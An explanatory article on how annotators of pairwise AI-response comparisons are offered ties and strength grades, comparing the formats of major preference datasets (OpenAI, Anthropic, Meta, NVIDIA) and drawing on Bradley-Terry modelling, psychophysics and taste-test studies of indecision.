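# Ties and strength grades in pairwise comparisons of AI responses

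## What is an annotator asked when comparing two model responses?

In a pairwise comparison, a person called an annotator judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that develop language models, the programs behind chatbots, pay people to make many such judgments. Meta's researchers collected over a million for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). The annotator reads the prompt and both responses, then picks an answer from a short list.

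In the simplest format, called a forced choice, the annotator must pick one response as the winner. Some developers also let the annotator choose a tie instead of a winner. Others ask for a strength grade, which records how much better the annotator thinks the winner is.

### One pair in three formats

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, includes several pairs of responses from its instructions to annotators. In one pair, the prompt is a request to discuss the benefits of renewable energy. Response 1 (three sentences, 50 words) names solar and wind power, contrasts them with finite fossil fuels, and adds that switching would benefit public health by cutting air and water pollution. Response 2 (three sentences, 43 words) names solar, wind and hydro power and mentions lower greenhouse gas emissions, less reliance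 on fossil fuels and the needs of future generations. Neither response contains an obvious error or goes into any depth.

Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider first whether a response follows the instructions in the prompt, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. The first three criteria barely distinguish the renewable-energy responses, since both do what the prompt requires, get their facts roughly right and consist of one plain paragraph. The annotator is left to decide whether the point about public health is worth seven more words.

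If an annotator slightly prefers Response 1, the label under a forced choice is "Response 1", just as it would be if Response 2 were gibberish. With a tie option, the label may be "Response 1" or "tie", depending on how small a preference the annotator thinks is worth reporting. A signed scale combines direction and strength in one number. On a scale from -3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), the label is -1.

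*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) formally separates a label of this last kind into a direction and an ordinal strength. "Ordinal" means that a 2 is stronger than a 1, but not necessarily twice as strong. Developers who keep only the direction binarise the label, so the -1 becomes "Response 1", as in the forced choice.

The official answer for the renewable-energy pair was -2, "better", but the justification printed with it is tentative: one could consider Response 1 better because of its additional information. The instructions reserve "slightly better" (-1) for responses that are similarly appropriate and differ in some minor way, which seems to fit the pair at least as well. Under their tie-breaking rule, annotators who find two responses otherwise equal should prefer the shorter one, which would make the label 1, in favour of Response 2. So -2,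 -1 and 1 are all defensible labels for this pair.

That scale has no 0, but other datasets offer a middle option for ties. A tie can mean that two responses are equally good or equally useless. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had one option for responses of equal merit and another for pairs in which both were wrong or a reliable judgment was impossible.

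### What the comparisons are for

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. It is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a core intuition for why comparisons work so well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single quality score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

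The reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number, a score, instead of predicting the next word. Meta's team sampled several responses to a prompt and trained the chat model on the one with the highest score. In later rounds they also used the score as the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm. An annotator's label therefore affects the chat model only indirectly, through scores for responses that no annotator has read. The label is also purely relative. Lambert points out that the better of two responses may still be incorrect.

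To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, turns this into

P(Response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

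The function σ is the logistic function, and r₁ − r₂ is the reward gap. Only the gap matters: scores of 0 and 1 imply the same choices as scores of 100 and 101. Training then consists of adjusting the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

loss = −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser).

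| Reward gap in favour of the winner | Probability of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so every forced-choice label pushes the two scores further apart, both for the renewable-energy pair and for a pair with one absurd response. The push weakens as the gap widens (its size is one minus the probability in the table), but only labels favoring the other response can stop it. If 73 annotators out of 100 chose Response 1 and 27 chose Response 2, the total loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1.

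Labels that only name the winner can therefore show how large a difference is if there are many of them on the same pair or on similar pairs, but often there are too few. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) usually collected a single label per comparison in order to cover more comparisons. A strength grade provides some of the missing information from one person, and developers can use it in the loss, for instance as a margin that they subtract from the reward gap.

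*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but computes the reward from how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

### A noisy difference and its categories

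Another reading of the Bradley-Terry formula extends to ties and grades. It assumes that the annotator perceives a quality difference equal to the reward gap plus random noise, and reports the category that this perceived difference falls into. The noise covers whatever varies from one judgment to the next, such as attention, mood, or which sentence stood out. A forced choice has two categories, above zero and below zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability that the perceived difference is above zero is exactly σ(gap).

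*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) traces the idea, which predates the formula, to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. The version of the model named after Thurstone uses normally distributed noise and gives nearly identical estimates.

Representing ties and grades requires more cut-off points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places several thresholds on the reward-gap scale, each marking the boundary between two adjacent answer categories. Pairs that the annotator finds about equal fall in a middle zone around zero. The table below applies this to the renewable-energy pair, assuming a true gap of 0.5 in favour of Response 1. The gap and thresholds are invented for illustration.

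| Format | Thresholds | Chance of each label |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0 | Response 1: 62%; Response 2: 38% |
| Choice with a tie | −0.5, 0.5 | Response 1: 50%; tie: 23%; Response 2: 27% |
| Signed scale without a 0 | −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 | Response 1 much better (-3): 8%; better (-2): 30%; slightly better (-1): 24%; Response 2 slightly better (1): 20%; better (2): 15%; much better (3): 3% |

With a gap this small, two annotators working independently would name the same winner only 53% of the time. Some careful annotators would call Response 2 "better".

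*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes a direct check of whether this much noise is realistic. Participants judged 75 pairs a second time and preferred the same response in both sessions in 68.0% of cases. If every pair had the same gap and nobody chose the middle option, that rate would correspond to picking the better response 80% of the time, or a gap of about 1.4.

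Repeat judgments matched more often when the original answer was "much better" (73.9%) than when it was "slightly better" (58.6%). This is expected, since noise reverses a small perceived difference more easily than a large one. But the groups were small (34 of 46 judgments matched, compared with 17 of 29), and the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points. The study is therefore decent evidence that judgments are noisy, but weaker evidence that stronger grades are more repeatable.

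### Size of the difference or confidence in the choice

In the noisy-difference picture, a strength grade reflects how large a difference the annotator perceives. A large perceived difference suggests both that the winner is much better and that the annotator has probably picked the right one. If every pair is equally noisy, a scale for the size of the difference and a scale for confidence would rank the pairs the same way.

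Some pairs are noisier than others, so a grade for the size of the difference can disagree with a grade for confidence. If two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, an annotator can be certain which is better and still think the difference trivial, so the size grade should be low and the confidence grade high. If two responses give different years for an obscure battle and one year is correct, that response is much better, but an annotator who cannot check the date has little idea which one it is. The size grade should then be high and the confidence grade low.

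Whether an annotator reports the size of the difference or their confidence in it depends on the wording of the options. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked for size. Their annotators also rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the instructions tied the grades to the difference between those ratings: at most 1 point for "slightly better", 1 or 2 points for "better", and at least 2 for "much better". The labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* instead reported, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Meta's top three grades described size, but its lowest, "negligibly better / unsure", combined size and confidence, so an annotator who saw no real difference and one who couldn't tell which of two conflicting dates was right would have given the same answer.

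Annotators can also be asked separately how confident they are. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) did this when annotators compared pieces of generated music, judging which piece was better music and which followed the instructions better. Their average confidence in the judgment about instructions was 3.67 when the same piece won on both counts and 3.17 when the two judgments diverged. The paper interprets the divergent cases as more ambiguous or as involving a trade-off. Annotators facing a trade-off may have low confidence even when the two pieces are not nearly alike.

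Some signals of preference strength require no extra question. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares annotators' own "slight" or "clear" ratings with two such signals, the time they took and the agreement among four annotators. Response time performed poorly, possibly because annotators also had to fill in justifications and other fields, which obscured any link between speed and strength.

Confidence ratings have a practical advantage over ratings of how much better a response is, in that developers can check them. OpenAI's researchers calculated the confidence level above which each labeler's labels should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. There is no comparable test for a rating of "much better," which can only be compared with someone else's sense of what counts as "much."

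### Measuring agreement on graded labels

Counting how often two annotators give the same label works for a forced choice, but on a signed scale it treats a -2 against a -1 as no better than a -2 against a 3. Researchers therefore often use weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the common quadratic version the penalty is the square of the distance between the two labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which covers an earlier set of ratings from 0 to 4, uses this version so that a 0 against a 4 costs far more than a 0 against a 1. The formula is

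weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The penalty expected by chance is the average squared distance between labels when every label from one annotator is paired with every label from the other.

Suppose Ana labels four pairs -2, -1, 1 and 2, and Ben labels them -2, 1, 1 and 2. They differ on one pair, by 2. The penalties are the squared differences, 0, 4, 0 and 0, which average 1. The chance penalty is 5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Carla labels the same pairs 2, -1, 1 and 2. She also differs from Ana on only one pair, but by 4, so the average penalty is 4. The chance penalty is again 5, so weighted kappa drops to 0.2. Simple agreement is 75% in both cases.

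A high weighted kappa does not guarantee that annotators agree about which response is better. Answers of -1 and 1, where the annotators prefer different responses, get the same penalty of 4 as answers of 1 and 3, where they prefer the same one.

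## Which answer options do the major preference datasets offer?

If an annotator slightly preferred Response 1 of the renewable-energy pair, OpenAI's summarisation project would have counted that preference as a full win. Anthropic might well have discarded it, and at NVIDIA it could have ended up as a tie. Tracing a label is easier if we separate the options the annotator saw, the label the company released and the label it used in training.

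The table below lists the answer options in eight datasets. OpenAI collected the first three. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes comparisons between answers that a model had researched on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to carry out requests. Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The other four are Meta's data for two generations of its Llama chat models, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

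| Dataset | Options the annotator saw | Released label | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Nine-point scale of confidence that one summary is better | 64,832 comparisons | Winner only |
| WebGPT | A much better, A better, equally good, B better, B much better | Score from −1 to 1, with 0 for a tie (19,578 comparisons) | Winner only; ties count as half a win for each side |
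| InstructGPT | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses, ties encouraged | Not released | Winner of each pair; ties dropped |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Row of A and B buttons of varying strength, no tie button | Winner only, without the weakest preferences | The same |
| Llama 2 | Forced choice, then significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better / unsure | Not released | Winner, with a margin that depends on the grade |
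| Llama 3 | Forced choice, then one of four grades | Not released | Winner, from the top two grades only |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Much better, better or slightly better, in either direction, or "neither response is valid" | Rounded average from −3 to 3 | Averages other than 0 (7,118 pairs) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same | Rounded average from −3 to 3, including 0 (40,476 samples) | Averages other than 0 |

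In every dataset except InstructGPT's, annotators reported how strong their preference was or how confident they felt. OpenAI and Anthropic still gave every winner the same weight in training, so someone who saw only their training labels could easily assume that the annotators had made plain forced choices.

### OpenAI's scales and rankings

OpenAI's labelers first read each summary without the Reddit post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. They then answered on the nine-point confidence scale. Labelers could evidently express indifference, because the researchers excluded such answers when calculating agreement rates. The training used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which does not account for indifference or confidence, so a hesitant choice counts as much as a certain one.

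The researchers tested whether to remove low-confidence labels from the training data. These labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. However, the team used only labels above each labeler's confidence threshold to choose among finished reward models, apparently because the others were too noisy for evaluation.

WebGPT's annotators took about ten minutes per comparison. In the full procedure, they marked how well the references supported each claim in both answers, then compared the answers on several criteria, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, and finally gave a rating for overall usefulness. For most of the project, annotators had to complete every step in only a tenth of the comparisons, and only the final rating was compulsory in the rest.

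All of these ratings used the same five options, with "equally good" in the middle. Nakano and colleagues trained only on the rating for overall usefulness and merged "much better" with "better". They kept ties as soft labels, meaning training targets between 0 and 1. A tie had a target of 0.5, as if each answer had won half the time.

The released file gives each answer a score from −1 to 1 for the strength of the preference, and the two scores in a pair add up to zero. Users can therefore train on these strengths, which OpenAI ignored, or drop the ties it kept. Meta later reused the WebGPT data but counted only 13,333 comparisons, about a third fewer than the 19,578 released. Removing ties may account for much of the gap, since Meta's loss function only works on pairs with a winner, but *Llama 2* gives no reason.

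For InstructGPT, OpenAI replaced single comparisons with rankings, mainly to collect comparisons faster. Labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed.

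The interface encouraged labelers to rank responses of similar quality as equal, and OpenAI then dropped the tied pairs. If a labeler ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, the ranking loses only one of its six pairs, B against C. B and C both still lose to A and beat D, so training still pushes the reward model somewhat toward scoring them alike. Dropping a tie from a ranking therefore loses less information than dropping a tie between two responses that appear in no other comparison.

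A ranking shows which responses are better but not by how much. A's win over D counts as much as its win over B, even if D is nonsense and B is almost as good as A. The labelers also rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7, and the difference between two ratings could have served as a rough strength grade, but the reward model's loss uses only which response in each pair ranked higher.

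### Anthropic's weak preferences

Anthropic collected its comparisons during live conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two responses, and picked one to continue with. In most conversations, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Because the conversation could continue from only one response, this kind of interface requires a choice even when the two are equally good.

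Workers picked from a row of buttons marked A and B, with smaller letters towards the middle for weaker preferences. The instructions told workers to use the small A or B when they found two responses equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. The researchers then left out every comparison at the weakest strength and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted.

Together, the instruction and the filter have nearly the same effect as offering a tie option and then deleting the ties. They also delete real preferences, because a worker who thought Response 1 was very slightly better could press the same small button as one who saw no difference.

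OpenAI's experience with low-confidence summaries suggests that some of the deleted comparisons would have been useful. But Anthropic's labels were noisier. Its crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, while the labelers OpenAI had trained for summarisation agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time. The weakest preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers may therefore have contained little besides noise.

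Anthropic inferred some labels from workers' edits rather than their answers. Late in the project, it let some workers edit a response. When they did, it assumed the edited version was better and stored a comparison between that version and the original, in place of the comparison between the two model responses. Anthropic estimated that this affected less than 10% of the comparisons from that phase, which supplied about 22,000 of the 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness.

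### Meta's four grades

Annotators for Llama 2 wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and then graded their choice on the four-step scale in the table. They could not declare a tie. The closest option was the grade "negligibly better / unsure", but annotators gave it only after choosing a winner, and Meta kept that winner. The margin for this grade is zero in both versions of the loss that Meta tried, so the label has the same effect as an ordinary forced choice.

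For comparisons about safety, annotators also recorded which responses were safe. Both were safe in 47% of the safety data, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in the remaining 18%. Meta removed pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that people should prefer the safer response. When both responses were unsafe, the annotator still had to pick one, and the reward model learned to score one unsafe response above another.

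For Llama 3, annotators again had four grades, but Meta trained only on pairs given one of the top two and discarded pairs of similar responses. Meta would have used a slight preference in the renewable-energy pair to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.

### NVIDIA's missing "equal" option

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, annotators could not rate two responses as equal. Wang and colleagues left out this option because they wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look more closely at small differences. They cited the Anthropic and Llama 2 data as inspiration. Annotators could avoid choosing a winner only by selecting "neither response is valid", which NVIDIA reserved for pairs so bad that looking for the better response would be pointless.

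When an annotator chose that option for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, the researchers excluded only that annotation and could still use the other annotators' answers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, also an NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues removed the whole sample if even one annotator chose it.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on responses from two unnamed models, has separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". A visitor who finds both responses poor but usable can record that judgment, whereas an NVIDIA annotator would have to pick a winner.

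### How averaging brings ties back

NVIDIA collected three to five annotations for each pair, kept the three most similar, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. It excluded pairs where the highest and lowest of the three were more than 2 apart, which removed about 10% of the tasks in HelpSteer2-Preference. The table shows the procedure on a few sets of annotations.

| Annotations | Three most similar | Average | Result |
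|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, −1 | −2, −1, −1 | −1.33 | −1 (Response 1 slightly better) |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | −0.33 | 0 (tie) |
| −1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1 (Response 2 slightly better) |
| −2, −1, 1 | −2, −1, 1 | −0.67 | Excluded (3 apart) |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 1.33 | Excluded (4 apart) |

The fourth row contains the three defensible labels for the renewable-energy pair. If three annotators had each given a different one, the pair would have dropped out of the dataset.

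The average was 0 for 22% of the samples in HelpSteer2-Preference, or about 2,000 of the 9,125 that remained after the earlier filter. The researchers treated these samples as low-confidence preferences and left them out of training. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they released the averaged ties but again did not train their reward models on them.

These ties have a very specific origin. A −2 and a 1 are already too far apart to survive the filter, so three annotations can only average to 0 if all of them are −1 or 1 and they disagree. With three annotations, then, every tie is a two-to-one vote among people who all saw a slight difference. (A few pairs had only two usable annotations, and there a tie is a one-to-one vote.)

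A majority vote would have produced a winner in every two-to-one case. When OpenAI combined labels on its summaries, the most common label from three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. But the 77% figure includes unanimous votes, which are presumably more reliable than split ones, so it isn't enough to judge whether NVIDIA should have kept its two-to-one pairs.

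The number of annotators also affects how often ties appear. For example, two responses could be equal in quality, with each annotator picking −1 or 1 at random.

| Number of annotators | Chance of a recorded tie | Chance of a recorded winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 63% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

When five annotators choose between two answers, at least three must agree. The procedure keeps those three as the most similar and drops the other two, including any who disagreed. The extra annotators therefore make it impossible to recognise a pair with no real difference, when they should make it easier. Real annotators also use the stronger grades, so the actual percentages will differ, but the selection rule still shifts them in the same direction.

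This weakens one piece of evidence for leaving out the "equal" option. Annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference had also rated each response separately for helpfulness. When the two ratings were equal, the comparison still produced a winner in 45.5% of cases. The researchers took this as evidence that comparisons reveal differences too fine for separate ratings. Comparisons may do so, but random choices between −1 and 1 would produce a winner in 25% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of annotators.

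### More "unsure" answers as models improve

The share of near-ties also depends on the responses that annotators see. Meta collected the Llama 2 data in weekly batches and regularly switched to better models to write the responses. Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Meta's researchers explain that annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses.

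The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The final three batches, from the weeks when clear winners were least common, make up 45% of the 1,418,091 comparisons.

Anthropic's researchers also found that the reward model predicted workers' choices less accurately for pairs in which both responses had high reward-model scores, and accuracy fell further as they raised the minimum score. They suggested that good responses are harder to tell apart and have similar scores, and that the training data contained few of them. They also noticed that choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated.

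Meta's explanation is plausible, but better models were not the only change between the first batch and the last. Meta had asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), and new annotators joined throughout. Long answers to hard questions can leave an annotator unsure even when one of them is much better. Since Meta's lowest grade covers both negligible differences and unsure annotators, we can't tell from the labels how much of the increase came from each.

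The trend raises costs for a developer who discards weak preferences. If 20% of labels fall into the discarded grade, the developer pays for an average of 1.25 comparisons per usable label. At 50%, the average rises to 2.

HelpSteer3-Preference shows that later models do not always produce more near-ties. NVIDIA used 17 models that were popular in August 2024, a year after Llama 2, but the averaged labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster around −2 and 2 rather than 0. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that the company supplying those annotators may have trained them to give stronger judgments, or that the prompts were harder than in HelpSteer2-Preference. The choice of pairs probably mattered too. Each pair came from two different models, whereas Meta compared variants of its own chat model. The 17 models also differed greatly in size, and included some with 2 billion parameters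 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 340 billion.

A developer who wants more clear winners can therefore pair less similar models. Meta, however, used its own latest models because a reward model's accuracy can quickly fall on kinds of responses it has not seen in training, and it will have to score the newest chat model's responses.

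## What changes when annotators may declare a tie?

A tie option matters most when annotators see no clear winner, because a forced choice records their answers as if they were certain.

### What a forced choice can recover

One reason to leave out ties is that they let annotators avoid the effort of choosing. A tie is the easiest answer to give, since it doesn't commit the annotator to a preference and a reviewer can rarely prove it wrong. NVIDIA left out the "equal" option partly to discourage this. The other reason is that an annotator who would have declared a tie may still lean slightly towards the better response, and many slight preferences provide useful information when combined.

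The noisy-difference model gives a rough estimate of how much forced choices reveal about weak preferences. In the renewable-energy example, with a gap of 0.5 in favour of Response 1 and thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, 23% of annotators declare a tie. If those annotators had to choose, and went with whichever response seemed even marginally better, about 53% would pick Response 1. It would take roughly 1,100 such answers for the 3-point excess over 50% to reach twice its standard error. So forcing a choice recovers weak preferences if there are many such answers and nothing else influences them.

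### When guesses follow a pattern

Suppose 100 annotators see no difference between two responses but have to choose one anyway. If each annotator is equally likely to pick either one, about 50 will pick each response, give or take 5. With 10,000 annotators, the share will almost always be within one percentage point of 50%. The reward gap that best fits these labels is close to zero, which is correct.

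Now suppose that 60% of the guesses go to Response 2. The count is 40 to 60, and the best-fitting gap under the Bradley-Terry model is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of Response 2. Adding annotators doesn't correct this, because 10,000 of them would split 4,000 to 6,000, which gives the same false gap with a smaller margin of error.

Biased guesses can also outweigh real preferences. Suppose 100 undecided annotators are forced to choose and favor Response 2 by 60 to 40, while another 100 see a difference and prefer Response 1 by 55 to 45. Response 2 wins by 105 votes to 95. If the undecided annotators had all been able to declare a tie and had done so, the same 200 people would have given 55 votes to Response 1, 45 to Response 2, and 100 ties.

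The damage from forced guesses depends on what the guesses follow. If undecided annotators favour whatever is on the right of the screen, the developer can cancel out this bias by showing the responses in each order half the time. The total then becomes 105 to 95, which dilutes the real preference from 55% to 52.5%, but the preferred response wins. Most preference datasets have few labels per pair, so the bias has to cancel out across pairs instead. A reward model scores a response's text without information about its position on the screen, so position-driven guesses only add noise to the training data.

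Length bias is more troublesome than position bias because length is a property of the response itself. If undecided annotators favour the longer response, swapping the order of the two responses does not remove the bias, and the reward model can learn to give long responses higher scores.

There is good evidence for position effects from outside AI. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, Amitay, Guiraud and colleagues (2013) asked each listener 800 times to pick the odd one out of three tones that were in fact identical. Listeners chose the first tone in 37.65% of trials, the second in 33.75% and the third in 28.60%, and 15 of the 17 listeners in the analysis favoured some position. They also switched between answers more often than expected by chance, so each listener's guesses weren't independent of one another.

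It seems to be an open question whether undecided annotators of AI text lean towards longer responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference they should lean towards shorter ones, because NVIDIA instructs annotators to break ties in favour of the shorter response. That rule makes the guesses predictable, but it also records "no difference" as a preference for the shorter response.

### Are annotators ever truly undecided?

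Only one of the twenty people in the tone experiment said afterwards that they had heard no differences. The others apparently mistook random fluctuations in their own hearing for differences between the tones. If annotators are like this, they are rarely undecided, and a forced choice mostly collects weak impressions rather than guesses. Part of the disagreement about forced choice is over which of the two it collects.

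Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has a formal model of the opposite view, called the indecision model. In this model, an observer perceives a noisy difference d between two stimuli, the second minus the first, and is undecided when d falls between a lower threshold δ₁ and an upper threshold δ₂. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) extended the model to several answer formats.

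The thresholds need not be the same distance from zero, so an observer can require stronger evidence for one answer than for the other. With three answer options, each judgment has its own answer. Under a forced choice, the observer has to convert undecided judgments into guesses. If g is the share of those guesses that go to the second stimulus, then

P(second chosen) = P(d > δ₂) + g × P(δ₁ < d < δ₂).

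Forced-choice data contain only the sum. The table below compares two imaginary annotators, using the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model. The first is undecided whenever the perceived difference, d, is between −0.5 and 0.5, and picks Response 2 in 60% of those guesses. The second is never undecided but has a slight bias toward Response 2, and picks it whenever d is above −0.1.

| True gap | First annotator picks Response 2 | Second annotator picks Response 2 | Ties from the first annotator, if allowed |
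|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in favour of Response 1 | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| 0 | 52% | 52% | 24% |
| 1 in favour of Response 2 | 74% | 75% | 20% |

It would take thousands of forced choices to tell these annotators apart. With a tie option, a few dozen answers would do.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show that this ambiguity can hide a real effect. It is well established that whether a line is vertical or horizontal affects how long it looks. They reanalysed data from two observers who had compared such lines in both formats. When the observers could report indecision, a model in which orientation had no effect fitted the data very badly. When they had to choose, that model fitted about as well as the correct one, provided it included an undecided zone with biased guessing.

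They also ran simulations with 2,000 sets of true values and 880 judgments per set. The three-option format recovered the true values more accurately than forced choice for the same number of judgments. However, the simulated observers all followed the indecision model, so the forced-choice data was bound to contain guesses. The result shows how much guessing reduces accuracy if it happens, but provides little evidence about how often people guess in practice.

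There is some evidence against the undecided zone. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted two models to 19 sets of judgments with clear decisional biases. On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, a model with a single threshold did better than the indecision model in 18 of them. But these were two-option data, where the two models can make nearly the same predictions, as in the table. The penalty will then usually favour the simpler model, even if observers are sometimes undecided, so I don't expect two-option data to settle the matter.

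### How readily people call two things equal

A tie option adds a source of variation, because each annotator must decide how small a difference is worth reporting. For example, two annotators, Dana and Eli, might both perceive a gap of 0.5 in favour of Response 1 in the renewable-energy pair, with the same amount of noise. Dana declares a tie only when the perceived difference is within 0.2 of zero, while Eli declares one whenever it is within 1.

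| Annotator | Response 1 | Tie | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 57% | 9% | 33% |
| Eli | 38% | 44% | 18% |

Eli declares almost five times as many ties as Dana. Eli chooses Response 1 in 67% of the comparisons where Eli names a winner, compared with 63% for Dana, because Eli reports only the larger differences. Eli was not careless and Dana did not have sharper judgment, though a developer who saw only the tie counts might conclude either. The observers whose data García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed also differed in how often they were undecided about similar stimuli.

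Taste tests can measure this habit directly. Researchers serve people two identical samples and ask which they prefer. Everyone states a preference when forced to choose, so researchers measure how many people stop picking once they can say "no preference".

Many consumers state a preference between identical samples even when they may report none. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers preference tests with identical samples. When the potato chip experiments offered a single "no preference" option, only about 30% of tasters chose it, wherever it stood on the answer sheet. The other 70% or so said they preferred one of the samples. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans.

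When the researchers offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, the share of "no preference" answers rose to as much as 60%. The chips were no more alike than before, so the extra options had made people more likely to decline to choose. Something similar would probably happen if developers replaced a single tie button with separate buttons for different kinds of tie.

These results count against the worry that people will declare ties to avoid choosing, at least for tasters, who lean towards stating a preference. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, call this tendency preference bias. Paid annotators may behave differently, because declaring a tie can save them several minutes of checking two long answers, while a taster saves almost no effort by saying "no preference".

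The results also show that a tie option doesn't stop all guessing. If 70 of 100 people still choose between identical responses, and 60% of them choose the second, the votes are 28 to 42. If the developer drops the ties, the second response still gets 60% of the votes, the same false gap as in the forced choice.

*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using pairs of identical samples to identify consumers who avoid answering "no preference", so that researchers can exclude their answers. Developers could identify annotators who avoid ties in the same way, using pairs of responses that differ only in trivial wording. They would need to establish their own baseline, though, because the share of people who state a preference between identical samples varies with the type of product (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, *Paired preference data with a no-preference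 option*).

### The missing experiment on AI text

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators of AI text to compare responses with or without a tie option. The effect of that option on preference data therefore has to be inferred from studies in which people compared tones, lines or potato chips. The percentages from those studies may not carry over, because comparing two responses takes longer than tasting two chips and involves several criteria at once.

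Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, used a tie option but had no forced-choice group to compare it with. Thirty-five people with teaching experience compared maths tutoring by humans and by a language model on qualities such as empathy and conciseness. The annotators saw only the first five turns of each conversation. Because such short extracts could be hard to judge, the researchers offered "Both are Equal" but asked annotators to use it sparingly. Such an instruction probably makes annotators behave more like Dana than Eli.

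The researchers also gave the 210 pairs to three language models, which never chose "Both are Equal". In some cases, though, a model changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the conversations, and they counted those cases as ties. Asking a model once in each order is a cheap way to find answers that depend on position. It works less well with people, who cost more and may remember their first answer.

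### Four meanings of a tie

Even an annotator who uses the option as intended may mean several things by it. The table gives an example of each.

| Reason for the tie | Example | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both responses correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia | Close to zero |
| Equally bad | Both responses name Sydney | Close to zero |
| Cannot tell | The responses give different dates for an obscure battle, and the annotator cannot check | Possibly large, direction unknown |
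| Depends on the reading of the prompt | Asked about Mercury, one response describes the planet and the other the metal | Large for either reading, in opposite directions |

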